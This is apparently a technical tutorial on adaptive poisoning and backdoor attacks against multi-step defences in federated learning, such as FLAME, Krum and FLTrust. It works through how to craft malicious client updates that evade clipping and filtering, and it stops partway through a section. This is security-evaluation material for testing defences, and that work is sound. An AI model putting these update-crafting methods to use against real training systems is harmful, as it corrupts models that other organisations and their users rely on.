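# Adaptive attacks on multi-step defences in federated learning, and how to evaluate a defence against them

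## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the basic defences

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. The owners' machines, called clients, each train a copy of the model on local data and send only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name with mobile phones in mind. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's defences, Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

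The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check how a client produced the change it sent. A malicious client can exploit this to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Defences therefore process the changes that clients send. Many are multi-step defences, which apply two or more operations in order. For example, a defence might discard suspicious changes, then shrink the long ones, then average what remains. An attacker who knows the defence can design an attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. To judge a multi-step defence, an evaluator has to find out what such an attacker can do to the result of the whole sequence, which depends on what each operation does to its input.

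### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current model, a long vector of numbers $w_t$, to the clients taking part. Client $k$ trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes, and subtracts the model it started from. The difference, $u_k$, is the client's update. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns all the updates into one change to the shared model. The standard rule, federated averaging, takes a mean weighted by the number of training examples $s_k$ that each client holds:

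$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_k \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}\, u_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, a step size that is often 1. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client sends the result of one training step per round. Clients report $s_k$ themselves and can exaggerate it, so *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) weights all clients equally, as do many other researchers who study attacks. With $n$ clients, the model then changes by $\eta$ times the plain average of the updates.

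A plain average gives every client unlimited influence. Suppose a model has only two parameters and three clients take part, with $\eta = 1$. Two honest clients send (1.0, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.6), whose mean is (1.1, 0.5). The third client wants the average to come out at (−1.0, −0.5), roughly the opposite direction. It multiplies that target by three, subtracts the two honest updates and sends (−5.2, −2.5). The server adds up the three updates, divides by three and gets exactly (−1.0, −0.5). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same arithmetic works for any number of clients, any target and any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

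An attacker needs to know the honest updates to hit the target exactly, but can come close without knowing them. Late in training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel each other. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses this in an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains the model it wants, subtracts the current model and multiplies the difference by $n/\eta$. With 100 clients and $\eta = 1$, the factor is 100, and averaging produces a model close to the attacker's. In the paper's experiments, one attacker planted a working backdoor in a single round.

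### What the attacker changes, and how to measure the damage

An attacker can poison the training data or the update itself. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples on the clients it controls and lets the ordinary training program run. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) demonstrates this on a small scale with handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and malicious clients held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. With one malicious client, the final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two it classified 96.2% of them as 7s. The set-up favours the attacker because only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s, so two malicious clients outnumbered it.

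In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and needs far fewer clients than in data poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two attacks on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Model replacement, a form of model poisoning, reached 50% accuracy on the planted behaviour with eight malicious clients, while data poisoning needed 400.

Attacks also differ in their goal. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy in general. Evaluators measure it by comparing the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs with that of a model trained without the attack. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which may be an added pattern, such as a white square in the corner of an image, or a natural feature, such as a car being green. Evaluators measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the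 trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Fung and colleagues also use "attack success rate" for the share of 1s that the model classifies as 7s, although their attack has no trigger, so readers have to check which inputs a given success rate counts.

Evaluating a backdoor attack requires measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as the attack's success rate. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil* that an operator who sees the accuracy collapse will not deploy the model, which leaves the attacker with nothing to exploit. Khan and colleagues rate backdoors as much weaker than untargeted attacks because backdoors affect only some inputs. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) stress in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that backdoors are harder to detect, since the defender often does not know which inputs to test. An attack's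 method is separate from its goal. Researchers often pair data poisoning with backdoors and model poisoning with untargeted damage, but model replacement is a backdoor attack that works by model poisoning.

### The operations that defences draw on

The most direct repair is to replace the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot shift far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of each parameter's values and averages the rest. In the three-client example, both rules (with $\beta = 1/3$) return (1.0, 0.4), and the attacker's −5.2 has no more effect than −1 would have. Both target extreme values in single coordinates. Yin and colleagues proved that, when honest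 clients' data come from one distribution, the remaining error grows in proportion to the share of malicious clients, so the attacker's influence is bounded but not zero.

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, judges whole updates. It assumes that at most $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

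The server keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The rule requires $2m+2 < n$, so defending against one attacker needs at least five clients. If the honest updates (0.9, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.3) are added to the earlier three, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The update (1.0, 0.4) then scores 0.04, the other honest updates score between 0.10 and 0.18, and the malicious one scores about 93.

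Because Krum scores each update only against its nearest neighbours, colluding clients cannot win selection by shifting the centre of the whole group. If the score covered all updates, some of them could send enormous values to move that centre, and another could send an update lying exactly on it and be selected. Multi-Krum, a common extension, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and so uses more of the honest ones. Practitioners have often preferred it for its results, but the first proof that it is robust came in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026). *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version of Krum that discards the $m$ most distant updates from each score, whereas the original discards $m+1$, so an attacker should know which version the server runs.

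Cosine filtering looks only at direction. The cosine distance between two updates is

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

which is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. Fung and colleagues preferred it to ordinary distance because an attacker can change the length of an update freely but cannot turn it without weakening the attack. What counts as suspicious varies between defences. Many filters discard updates that point away from the majority. FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues' own defence, does nearly the reverse and reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to one another, on the ground that colluding clients share one aim while honest clients have varied data. A third design, FLTrust, has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own and weight each client by the cosine between the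 client's update and the server's.

Norm clipping limits the length of each update and is used against boosted updates, such as those in model replacement. The server fixes a maximum length $M$ and replaces each update $u$ with $u / \max(1, \lVert u \rVert / M)$, which shortens longer updates to $M$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $M = 1.5$, the malicious update in the three-client example shrinks from length 5.8 to 1.5, becoming about (−1.35, −0.65), and the average becomes (0.28, 0.12). The model now moves in nearly the right direction, but at a quarter of the speed it would with only honest updates.

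Sun and colleagues tested a bound on update length using handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients in each round, one of them an attacker. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little Gaussian (random) noise to every parameter while keeping the bound of 5 weakened the backdoor further. The noise is meant to disrupt small planted changes that tests of length or direction miss. It also disrupts honest learning, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that noise strong enough to remove backdoors on its own seriously reduces the model's ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues warned that their attack might not be the strongest one within the bound.

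Fine-tuning is meant to overwrite a weakly planted backdoor after aggregation. The server trains the combined model $w$ further on a small set of clean examples to obtain $w'$, then keeps a mixture $(1-\gamma)w + \gamma w'$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Fenaux and colleagues adapted a fine-tuning schedule from centralised training and found that its high learning rate often destroyed the model's weights, so they limited the size of each training step. With this limit and 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor that one malicious client out of 20 had planted. The method requires the server to have such a dataset, but a server with much more clean data could train the model alone and would hardly need clients.

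### Why designers combine the operations

Each operation has a weakness, and attack papers soon found some of them. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes one in Krum. With millions of parameters in a modern model, even the best honest update lies far from the mean in at least some of them. If honest values scatter by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, an honest update typically lies $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. A malicious update that shifts every coordinate from the mean by half of $\sigma$ in a harmful direction lies only half as far away. Krum tends to select this update because it appears more central than any honest one. Since Krum keeps only one update, the attacker then controls the entire result. In the paper's experiments, the same small shifts also got past the trimmed mean.

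Bulyan, an early combination of defences, runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. This protects against a large error in a few parameters of an update that is otherwise close to the rest. It is less effective against small shifts spread over all parameters, and *A Little Is Enough* argues that an attack that gets past both components should be expected to get past Bulyan too.

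Later designs combine operations that fail against different kinds of malicious update. FLAME, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses a cosine filter, clipping and noise because a backdoored update may point the wrong way, be too long, or resemble honest updates in both respects. The filter and clipping reduce the amount of noise needed. Fenaux and colleagues classify operations by the size of the deviation from honest updates that each handles best. Filters and robust averages work best against large deviations, while fine-tuning works best against small ones, because removing a deeply planted backdoor takes so much retraining that the model loses what it learned from the clients. In their view, combining the two kinds of operation narrows the range of deviations an attacker can use.

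### Why uneven data blur the line

Most of these rules assume that honest updates resemble each other. That is reasonable when the clients' data are IID (independent and identically distributed, as if each client had drawn its examples at random from one pool), but in federated learning they seldom are. A phone holds one person's messages, for example, and McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining property of the setting from the start. When clients' data differ, their honest updates differ too. A filter strict enough to catch an attacker will then also discard an honest client with rare data, and loosening it to keep that client leaves room for an attacker. In the digits experiment, the only honest client holding 1s is an outlier.

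*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a benchmark of 17 defences and 15 attacks. The table gives the results for handwritten digits with FedSGD, averaged over the attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, IID | Same, non-IID | Attack success rate under data poisoning, IID | Same, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
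| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 20.4% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 11.8% | 30.3% |

Without an attack, uneven data lowered accuracy by only about three points, so the attacks account for most of the fall. The plain average drops too, so filtering mistakes don't explain all of the extra damage. But the median and FLAME lose about 40 points each, and the success rate of data poisoning against Krum more than triples. FLTrust holds up best, presumably because it compares clients with the server's clean data and does not need them to agree with one another. Norm clipping does nothing against data poisoning here. Most of the attacks in the benchmark were not designed for the defence they were tested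 against, so an adaptive attacker may well do more damage than these averages suggest.

Newer work has not solved this problem. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), Krum, the median and the trimmed mean still lose useful updates from honest clients and perform poorly on very uneven data.

### A few organisations or very many devices

Federated learning has two common forms, and an attacker's position differs greatly between them. In the cross-silo form, the clients are organisations such as hospitals. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts their typical number at 2 to 100, and each can join every round. In the cross-device form, the clients are phones or other small devices, and there can be up to ten billion of them. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round, and a given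 device will probably take part only once.

One corrupt hospital among 20 is 5% of the clients and takes part in every round. An attacker who wants 5% of a billion phones must compromise 50 million. With phones, the number of attackers per round also varies by chance. If 1% of a very large population is malicious and the server samples 100 devices, about 37% of rounds contain no attacker and about 8% contain three or more, which is too many for Krum with $m$ set to 2. Defences that rely on a client's history, such as FoolsGold, have little history to use when devices rarely return.

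Large deployments may also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server then cannot look for anomalies in individual updates. Krum, the median and cosine filters need individual updates, and clipping needs a way to prove an update's length without revealing the update. Fine-tuning can still be used because it works on the combined model.

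## Describing the whole defence and what the attacker knows

An evaluator needs a complete description of a defence before attacking it, because attacking only part of it can give a misleading result. Nguyen and colleagues report that researchers who planted backdoors in federated graph neural networks claimed that their attack bypassed FLAME, but had implemented only its clustering step and left out the clipping and the noise. The researchers corrected the claim after talking with FLAME's designers.

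Testing a defence without all of its steps can reverse the result. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random share of its data so that no clear gap separated malicious models from honest ones. The backdoor's success rate was 100% against FLAME's clustering step alone but 0% against the whole of FLAME, even though two thirds of the models the clustering step admitted were malicious.

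### A defence as a chain of functions

A multi-step defence with $K$ steps is a composition of functions:

$$A = A_K \circ \dots \circ A_2 \circ A_1$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that the function on its right runs first. Step $A_1$ receives all the clients' updates, $U = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$, and each later step receives the previous step's output. The result, $A(U)$, is the final aggregate, and the server computes the next model as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta A(U)$. If the defence ends by fine-tuning the model, the final aggregate is the whole change from $w_t$ to the repaired model.

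Researchers who prove robustness theorems already write defences as compositions. Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its $n-m$ nearest updates, including itself. It then passes the $n$ mixed updates to a robust rule such as the median. If $F_1$ is the mixing step and $F_2$ is the robust rule, the defence is $F_2 \circ F_1$. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) defines a general class of mixing steps for which the composition has a robustness guarantee whenever $F_2$ has one.

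Some steps destroy a robust rule's guarantee that its error is at most a constant times the spread of the honest updates. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves that clipping updates to any fixed length $C$ before applying the rule has this effect. If the honest updates are all identical and longer than $C$, their spread is zero, so the defence should return that same update, but clipping has already shortened it. The paper instead computes the threshold from the updates, shortening the $k = \lfloor 2(m/n)(n-m) \rfloor$ longest to the length of the next longest. When $m = 4$ of $n = 20$ clients are malicious, this shortens six updates.

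### What to record for each step

The formula is only useful if the evaluator knows exactly what each function does. Some of the examples below are defences that Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*. For each step, the evaluator should write down:

- What goes in and what comes out. A filter takes $n$ updates and returns some of them, clipping returns as many as it receives, and averaging returns one vector. Some steps also need the current model or clean data held by the server.
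- Which updates the step uses to compute its statistics. The median length of all updates can differ from the median length of those that passed a filter.
- The thresholds, and whether the server fixes them in advance or computes them anew each round.
- Any randomness. Bucketing, for example, shuffles the clients and averages their updates in small groups before the next step, so an attacker cannot predict which honest updates the server will mix with its own.
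- What the step remembers from earlier rounds. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past ones and scores the client by its average prediction error over several rounds. A test that simulates a single round would miss this.

It also matters where a step runs. Khan and colleagues classify defences partly by phase, and some of those phases take place on the clients. In MDAM, another of the defences, each client sends a running average of its gradients (its momentum) instead of its latest gradient. A malicious client can ignore this instruction and send any vector, so the step constrains only the honest clients, and the server's filter must still handle arbitrary vectors from the malicious ones.

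### Why the order matters

In this example, the honest updates are (1.0, 0.4), (1.2, 0.6), (0.9, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.3), and the malicious update is (−5.2, −2.5). The server clips updates to length 1.5 and discards any update more than 3 away from the coordinate-wise median, which is (1.0, 0.4).

If the filter runs first, the malicious update is 6.8 from the median and the server discards it. Clipping doesn't change the honest updates, and their average is (1.05, 0.45). If clipping runs first, the malicious update shrinks to about (−1.35, −0.65). It is then only 2.6 from the median, so it passes the filter and pulls the average down to (0.57, 0.23). The model moves about half as far as it does when the filter runs first, even though the steps and thresholds are the same.

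If a filter uses only an update's direction, clipping before or after filtering makes no difference to which updates pass, because clipping changes only an update's length. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) point this out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, which introduces the defence AlignIns. They still clip after filtering because they set the clipping threshold to the median length of the updates that passed, and they expect honest clients to determine that median more often once the filter has removed suspicious updates. FLAME also filters first, but it takes the median over all the updates, including the rejected ones. Its designers wanted the threshold to reflect honest clients' updates even if the filter wrongly removed some of them.

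Which median is safer depends on how well the filter works. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are malicious. If the filter removes all eight, the AlignIns median depends only on honest updates, while the FLAME median still counts the malicious ones. If the filter instead keeps all eight malicious updates and only three honest ones, the attacker can set the AlignIns median to any length, while the FLAME median still lies within the range of honest lengths.

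### FLAME step by step

Let $B$ be the set of $L$ clients that FLAME's filter admits and $S_t$ the median length of all $n$ updates in round $t$. The final aggregate is

$$A(U) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i \in B} u_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_t}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right) + z, \qquad z \sim N(0, \lambda^2 S_t^2 I)$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each parameter. The table sets out the four steps.

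| Step | In and out | Statistics | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine filter | $n$ models in, $L$ admitted | Cosine distances between all pairs | Smallest cluster: $n/2+1$ clients |
| Clipping | $L$ updates in, $L$ out | Lengths of all $n$ updates | Threshold $S_t$ |
| Averaging | $L$ updates in, one vector out | None | Equal weights |
| Noise | One vector in, one out | $S_t$ | $\lambda$ = 0.001 for images and words, 0.01 for network traffic |

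Only the noise is random, and no step stores a record of which clients it rejected in earlier rounds. The clipping step needs the lengths of updates that the filter has discarded, so the filter must pass on a list of all $n$ lengths along with the admitted updates.

The filter uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without needing their number in advance. It links the clients in order of increasing cosine distance, so that small groups grow and merge. FLAME considers only groups that contain more than half of the clients, keeps the one with the most even density and treats all other clients as outliers. Some earlier filters always split the clients into two clusters and discarded the smaller, which removed honest clients when there was no attack. An attacker could also evade these filters by planting several different backdoors at once, so that models carrying at least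 one of them ended up in the same cluster as the honest models.

FLAME's filter is designed to remove malicious models with a large angular deviation and leave other malicious models to clipping and noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 13.8% of the models it admitted were malicious. Most of the models it discarded were benign, and only 23.8% were malicious.

A description of the defence needs to explain how each step works, not just name it. Nguyen and colleagues tested a naive version of their defence, FLAME, with two-group clustering (k-means), a fixed clipping length of 1.0 and fixed noise. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 51.9% of the time against the naive version and 0% against FLAME. Ordinary accuracy was 60.2% with the naive version and 89.9% with FLAME.

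Even the original paper is unclear about what the filter compares. The text describes cosine distances between updates, but the equation and the algorithm compute them between whole models, $W_i = w_t + u_i$. The two distances can differ greatly. Let the current model be (10, 0), an honest update (0, 1) and a malicious update (0, −1). The updates point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2, but the resulting models, (10, 1) and (10, −1), are only 0.02 apart. If the attacker makes its update ten times longer, the distance between the updates stays at 2, while the distance between the models rises to 0.37. Nguyen and colleagues' argument that scaling up an update does not affect the filter therefore holds only if the filter compares updates.

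Later work differs on this point. *FLAIRS* (2023), a hardware implementation of FLAME, uses the difference between each client's model and the shared one. Fenaux and colleagues use whole models in the loss function of their attack. Yang and colleagues use gradients, and place clipping before the filter in their main text but after it in their appendix. Clipping before or after the filter gives the same final aggregate if distances are between updates and the median is over all clients. The order may change the aggregate if distances are between whole models, because clipping moves a client's model towards $w_t$ and so changes its angle. Evaluators should therefore state which version they test, and preferably test both.

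The theorem behind the noise step provides little assurance at FLAME's settings. FLAME sets $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$, a formula from differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger limit. FLAME uses $\varepsilon = 3705$ for images, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of $e^{3705}$, so the limit has no practical effect. The analysis also covers only linear models and relies on approximations, and the case for the noise in neural networks rests on experiments.

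### What malicious updates can move

The attacker cannot change the minimum cluster size, the equal weights or $\lambda$. It can influence the filter's decisions, the number of admitted clients $L$, the median $S_t$ and, through the median, the amount of noise.

Nguyen and colleagues say the attacker cannot influence the clipping threshold $S_t$, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that $S_t$ stays within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest. Suppose 12 honest clients send updates of length 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 2.1, with a median of 1.55. If eight malicious clients all send longer updates, the median of the 20 rises to 1.95, and if they all send shorter ones, it falls to 1.15. The attacker can thus move the threshold by about a quarter in either direction.

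Raising the threshold allows longer malicious updates but adds more noise, and lowering it shortens most of the honest updates. The median that sets the threshold includes rejected updates, so an attacker can let a few of its clients be rejected to move the threshold in favour of the others.

The filter affects the attacker's share of the average. Each admitted malicious update contributes at most $S_t/L$. If all 20 clients pass, eight malicious ones can contribute at most $0.40\,S_t$ in total. If the filter admits only 11 clients, the smallest possible cluster, and all eight malicious ones are among them, the limit rises to $0.73\,S_t$. An attacker can therefore gain influence by getting honest clients rejected, without making the malicious updates longer. Whether real updates can reach these limits depends on how the honest updates are distributed. Fenaux and colleagues broke FLAME with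 two malicious clients out of 20.

### Levels of attacker knowledge

The full-information attacker, which Fenaux and colleagues introduced as a new worst case for testing backdoor defences, knows the most. It knows the defence, its parameters and the updates of all honest clients before sending its own, so it can compute what every deterministic step will do to a candidate update. Against FLAME, it knows $S_t$ exactly before it commits to an update.

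A weaker attacker knows the defence but not the honest updates. It can estimate those updates by training on clean data that its own clients hold. FLAME assumes that the attacker fully knows the server's operations and controls fewer than half of the clients, but does not explicitly state that the attacker knows the honest updates.

An attacker who sees only the published model after each round is weaker still. It can still learn something, because the difference between two consecutive models is the final aggregate multiplied by $\eta$. The attacker can change its updates from round to round and observe how the model changes. When the clients are phones, it sees the model only in rounds for which the server selects one of its devices.

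An attacker can know the defence without knowing the honest updates, and Yang and colleagues varied both kinds of knowledge in their attacks on FLAME. On CIFAR-10 with 2% malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was 65% when the attacker knew both, 53% when it knew only the defence and 48% when it knew neither. With 20% malicious clients, the rates were 79%, 80% and 63%. The clients' CIFAR-10 data were IID, so the attacker's own data were representative of the other clients' data. But the rates were similarly close on handwritten characters with non-IID data and 20% malicious clients, at 93%, 92% and 86%.

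### The dispute over realism

Fenaux and colleagues justify the full-information attacker by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume a very powerful opponent so that security does not depend on what a real one knows. The logic is sound, because a full-information attacker can ignore its extra knowledge and carry out any attack available to a weaker attacker with the same number of clients. A defence that stops every full-information attack therefore stops every attack by these weaker attackers too. However, an experiment tests only some of the possible attacks, so it cannot show that a defence stops them all.

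Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such attackers do not exist in practice. They consider access to all clients' data impractical and object even more strongly to how many compromised clients researchers assume. They estimate that a phone to break into costs about \$25, so controlling 25% of a keyboard app's billion installations would cost over \$6 billion in devices alone. An attacker with that much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. They put the practical limit on compromised clients at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

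Within those limits, untargeted attacks did much less damage than earlier work had suggested. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%, still a serious loss for so few attackers. With robust rules, including simple norm clipping, accuracy mostly fell by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

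These results are good evidence about untargeted attacks on large phone networks. They do not cover backdoors, and they are less relevant to small groups of organisations such as hospitals. For such groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make model poisoning unlikely. That is a judgement about how institutions behave, and these safeguards offer little protection against a dishonest employee.

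Both sides accept that the attacker may know the defence, since even the attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues call practical know the aggregation rule. The two sides disagree about whether the attacker can see the honest updates and how many clients are malicious. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that seeing the honest updates is often only a modest advantage, so the implausibility of that access is a weak reason to dismiss a successful attack. But the smallest share of malicious clients they tested, 2%, is 200 times the proposed limit for model poisoning, so the objection about the number of malicious clients still stands.

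Full information is the right assumption when testing whether a defence is robust in general, but a successful attack under this assumption does not show that a particular deployment is in danger. To check this, the evaluator can remove the attacker's knowledge one piece at a time, reduce the number of malicious clients to a plausible level and see when the attack stops working.

### Secrets the server may keep

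Cryptographers assume the opponent knows the algorithm but not the secret key. In federated learning, the closest equivalent to the key is the server's random draws. Under the definition by Fenaux and colleagues, the attacker knows the algorithm and its parameters, and the evaluator should state separately whether the attacker also learns the draws. Against FLAME, a full-information attacker can calculate the standard deviation of the noise, $\lambda S_t$, but should not know the noise vector $z$ in advance. The attacker therefore has to choose an update that works well on average over many possible draws.

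Some defences use randomness to make tailored attacks harder. *MixTailor* (2022) has the server pick its aggregation rule at random each round from a fixed set. The attacker may know the set, but must send its update without knowing which rule the server will use. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2024) argues that such a mixture is only as good as its worst rule, because the average effect of a malicious update on the mixture is the average of its effects on the individual rules.

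The reply is strictly correct if one of the rules gives a client unlimited influence, as plain averaging does, because a fraction of an unlimited effect is still unlimited. If all the rules limit the effect, choosing among them at random does better than always using the worst one. Suppose three of four rules ignore a malicious update and the fourth shifts the model by 8 units. The average shift is 2 units per round, but the attacker can still expect to succeed about 25 times in 100 rounds. In that case randomness slows the attack without stopping it, so a test over a few rounds could make the defence look stronger than it is.

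The server may also keep its clean data secret, but this gives limited protection, because Fenaux and colleagues propose that an attacker can use its own clean data to imitate a test that the server runs on private data. The server's random draws are harder to imitate if they stay secret in the experiment. If the attack code and the simulated server share a random seed, the attacker may be able to reproduce those draws, which gives it knowledge that no real attacker would have. The evaluator should use separate seeds and repeat the attack over many server draws.

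## Stating the attack's objective on the final aggregate

An evaluator who imitates an attacker that knows the defence has to write the attacker's aim as a quantity to maximise. In a step-by-step attack, the malicious update should do as much harm as possible while passing each step's test, so it must be short enough to escape clipping and similar enough to honest updates to get through the filter. In an end-to-end attack, the attacker computes its objective on the final aggregate, or on the final model if the defence also repairs the model. The difference matters because an update can pass every test without changing the result, and can still alter the result even if the server discards it.

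### Three objectives

Number the clients so that the first $m$ of the $n$ are malicious. If they behaved honestly, the final aggregate would be $a$. When they send $v_1, \dots, v_m$ instead, it is $a'$:

$$a = A(u_1,\dots,u_n), \qquad a' = A(v_1,\dots,v_m,u_{m+1},\dots,u_n)$$

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, push the aggregate against the direction of honest training. Let $s$ contain +1 for each parameter that $a$ would increase and −1 for each that it would decrease. The attacker solves

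$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_m} \; s^\top (a - a')$$

which adds up how far the attack moves each parameter the wrong way. If the honest aggregate is (1.1, 0.5) and the attack turns it into (−1.0, −0.5), the objective is 2.1 + 1.0 = 3.1. Only the sign of the honest change counts, so a parameter that honest training barely moves has the same weight as one that it moves a lot.

The inner product manipulation attack, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, has a related aim that does take size into account. Let $b$ be the plain average of the honest updates. The attacker tries to make $b^\top a'$ negative, so that the model moves backwards overall. Many robust rules guarantee only that the aggregate lies within some distance of $b$. When $b$ is short, as it is late in training, an aggregate within that distance can still point in the opposite direction.

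Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, maximise distance instead:

$$\max_{\gamma} \; \lVert b - a' \rVert, \qquad v_i = b + \gamma p$$

All malicious clients send the same update. The attacker fixes its direction $p$ in advance and searches only for the scale $\gamma$. The paper tries three directions: the reverse of $b$, the reversed signs of $b$, and the negative of the honest updates' standard deviation in each coordinate. The third makes the largest changes in the coordinates where honest clients disagree most.

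Maximising how far the aggregate moves is a poor objective if the attacker doesn't also specify the direction. Fang and colleagues compared their directed objective with one that maximises total deviation in either direction, using handwritten digits and 20 malicious clients out of 100. Under the trimmed mean, the error rate was 12% without an attack, 10% with the undirected objective and 52% with the directed one. Under the median, the rates were 13%, 12% and 29%. This is probably because an attack that maximises only distance often pushes parameters further in the direction they were already moving. Krum was the exception, with error rates of 87% for the undirected objective and 80% for the directed one.

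Fixing $p$ reduces this problem but does not remove it. The standard-deviation direction is negative in every coordinate, so it opposes honest training only where the honest change is positive. Even fully reversing $b$ can improve the model. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that doing so against Krum raised accuracy on handwritten digits, although it reduced accuracy to random guessing on Purchase, a task with 100 classes.

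The choice of reference point also matters. A defence's output can differ from the plain average $b$ even without an attack, especially if the clients' data are uneven, so measuring from $b$ counts the defence's own error as damage. Measuring from $a$, as Fang and colleagues do, avoids this.

Both objectives are proxies for the attacker's real goal, lower accuracy at the end of training, and they can be poor ones. Fang and colleagues show that their attack on the trimmed mean is optimal for their own objective in a single round. Yet when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested both attacks on the Purchase dataset, with the honest updates fully known to the attacker, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's lowered it by 23.4. An evaluator should therefore try several objectives and compare the trained models.

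For a backdoor, the attacker works with the losses of the resulting model $w'$:

$$\min_{v_1,\dots,v_m} \; L_{\text{backdoor}}(w') + \rho\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(w'), \qquad w' = w_t + \eta a'$$

The first loss is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on inputs containing the trigger. The second is low when the model performs well on ordinary inputs, and $\rho$ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. If the defence ends with fine-tuning, $w'$ is the fine-tuned model, so the attacker gains nothing from a backdoor that fine-tuning would erase.

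### Carrying the objective through every step

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, show what an end-to-end objective looks like for a defence with several operations. FLTrust weights each client by a trust score, the cosine $c_i$ between the client's update and the server's own update $u_0$, with negative values set to zero. Before averaging, it rescales every update to the length of $u_0$. With $e_i$ as client $i$'s update divided by its length, the final aggregate is

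$$A(U) = \lVert u_0 \rVert \; \frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\, e_i}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)}$$

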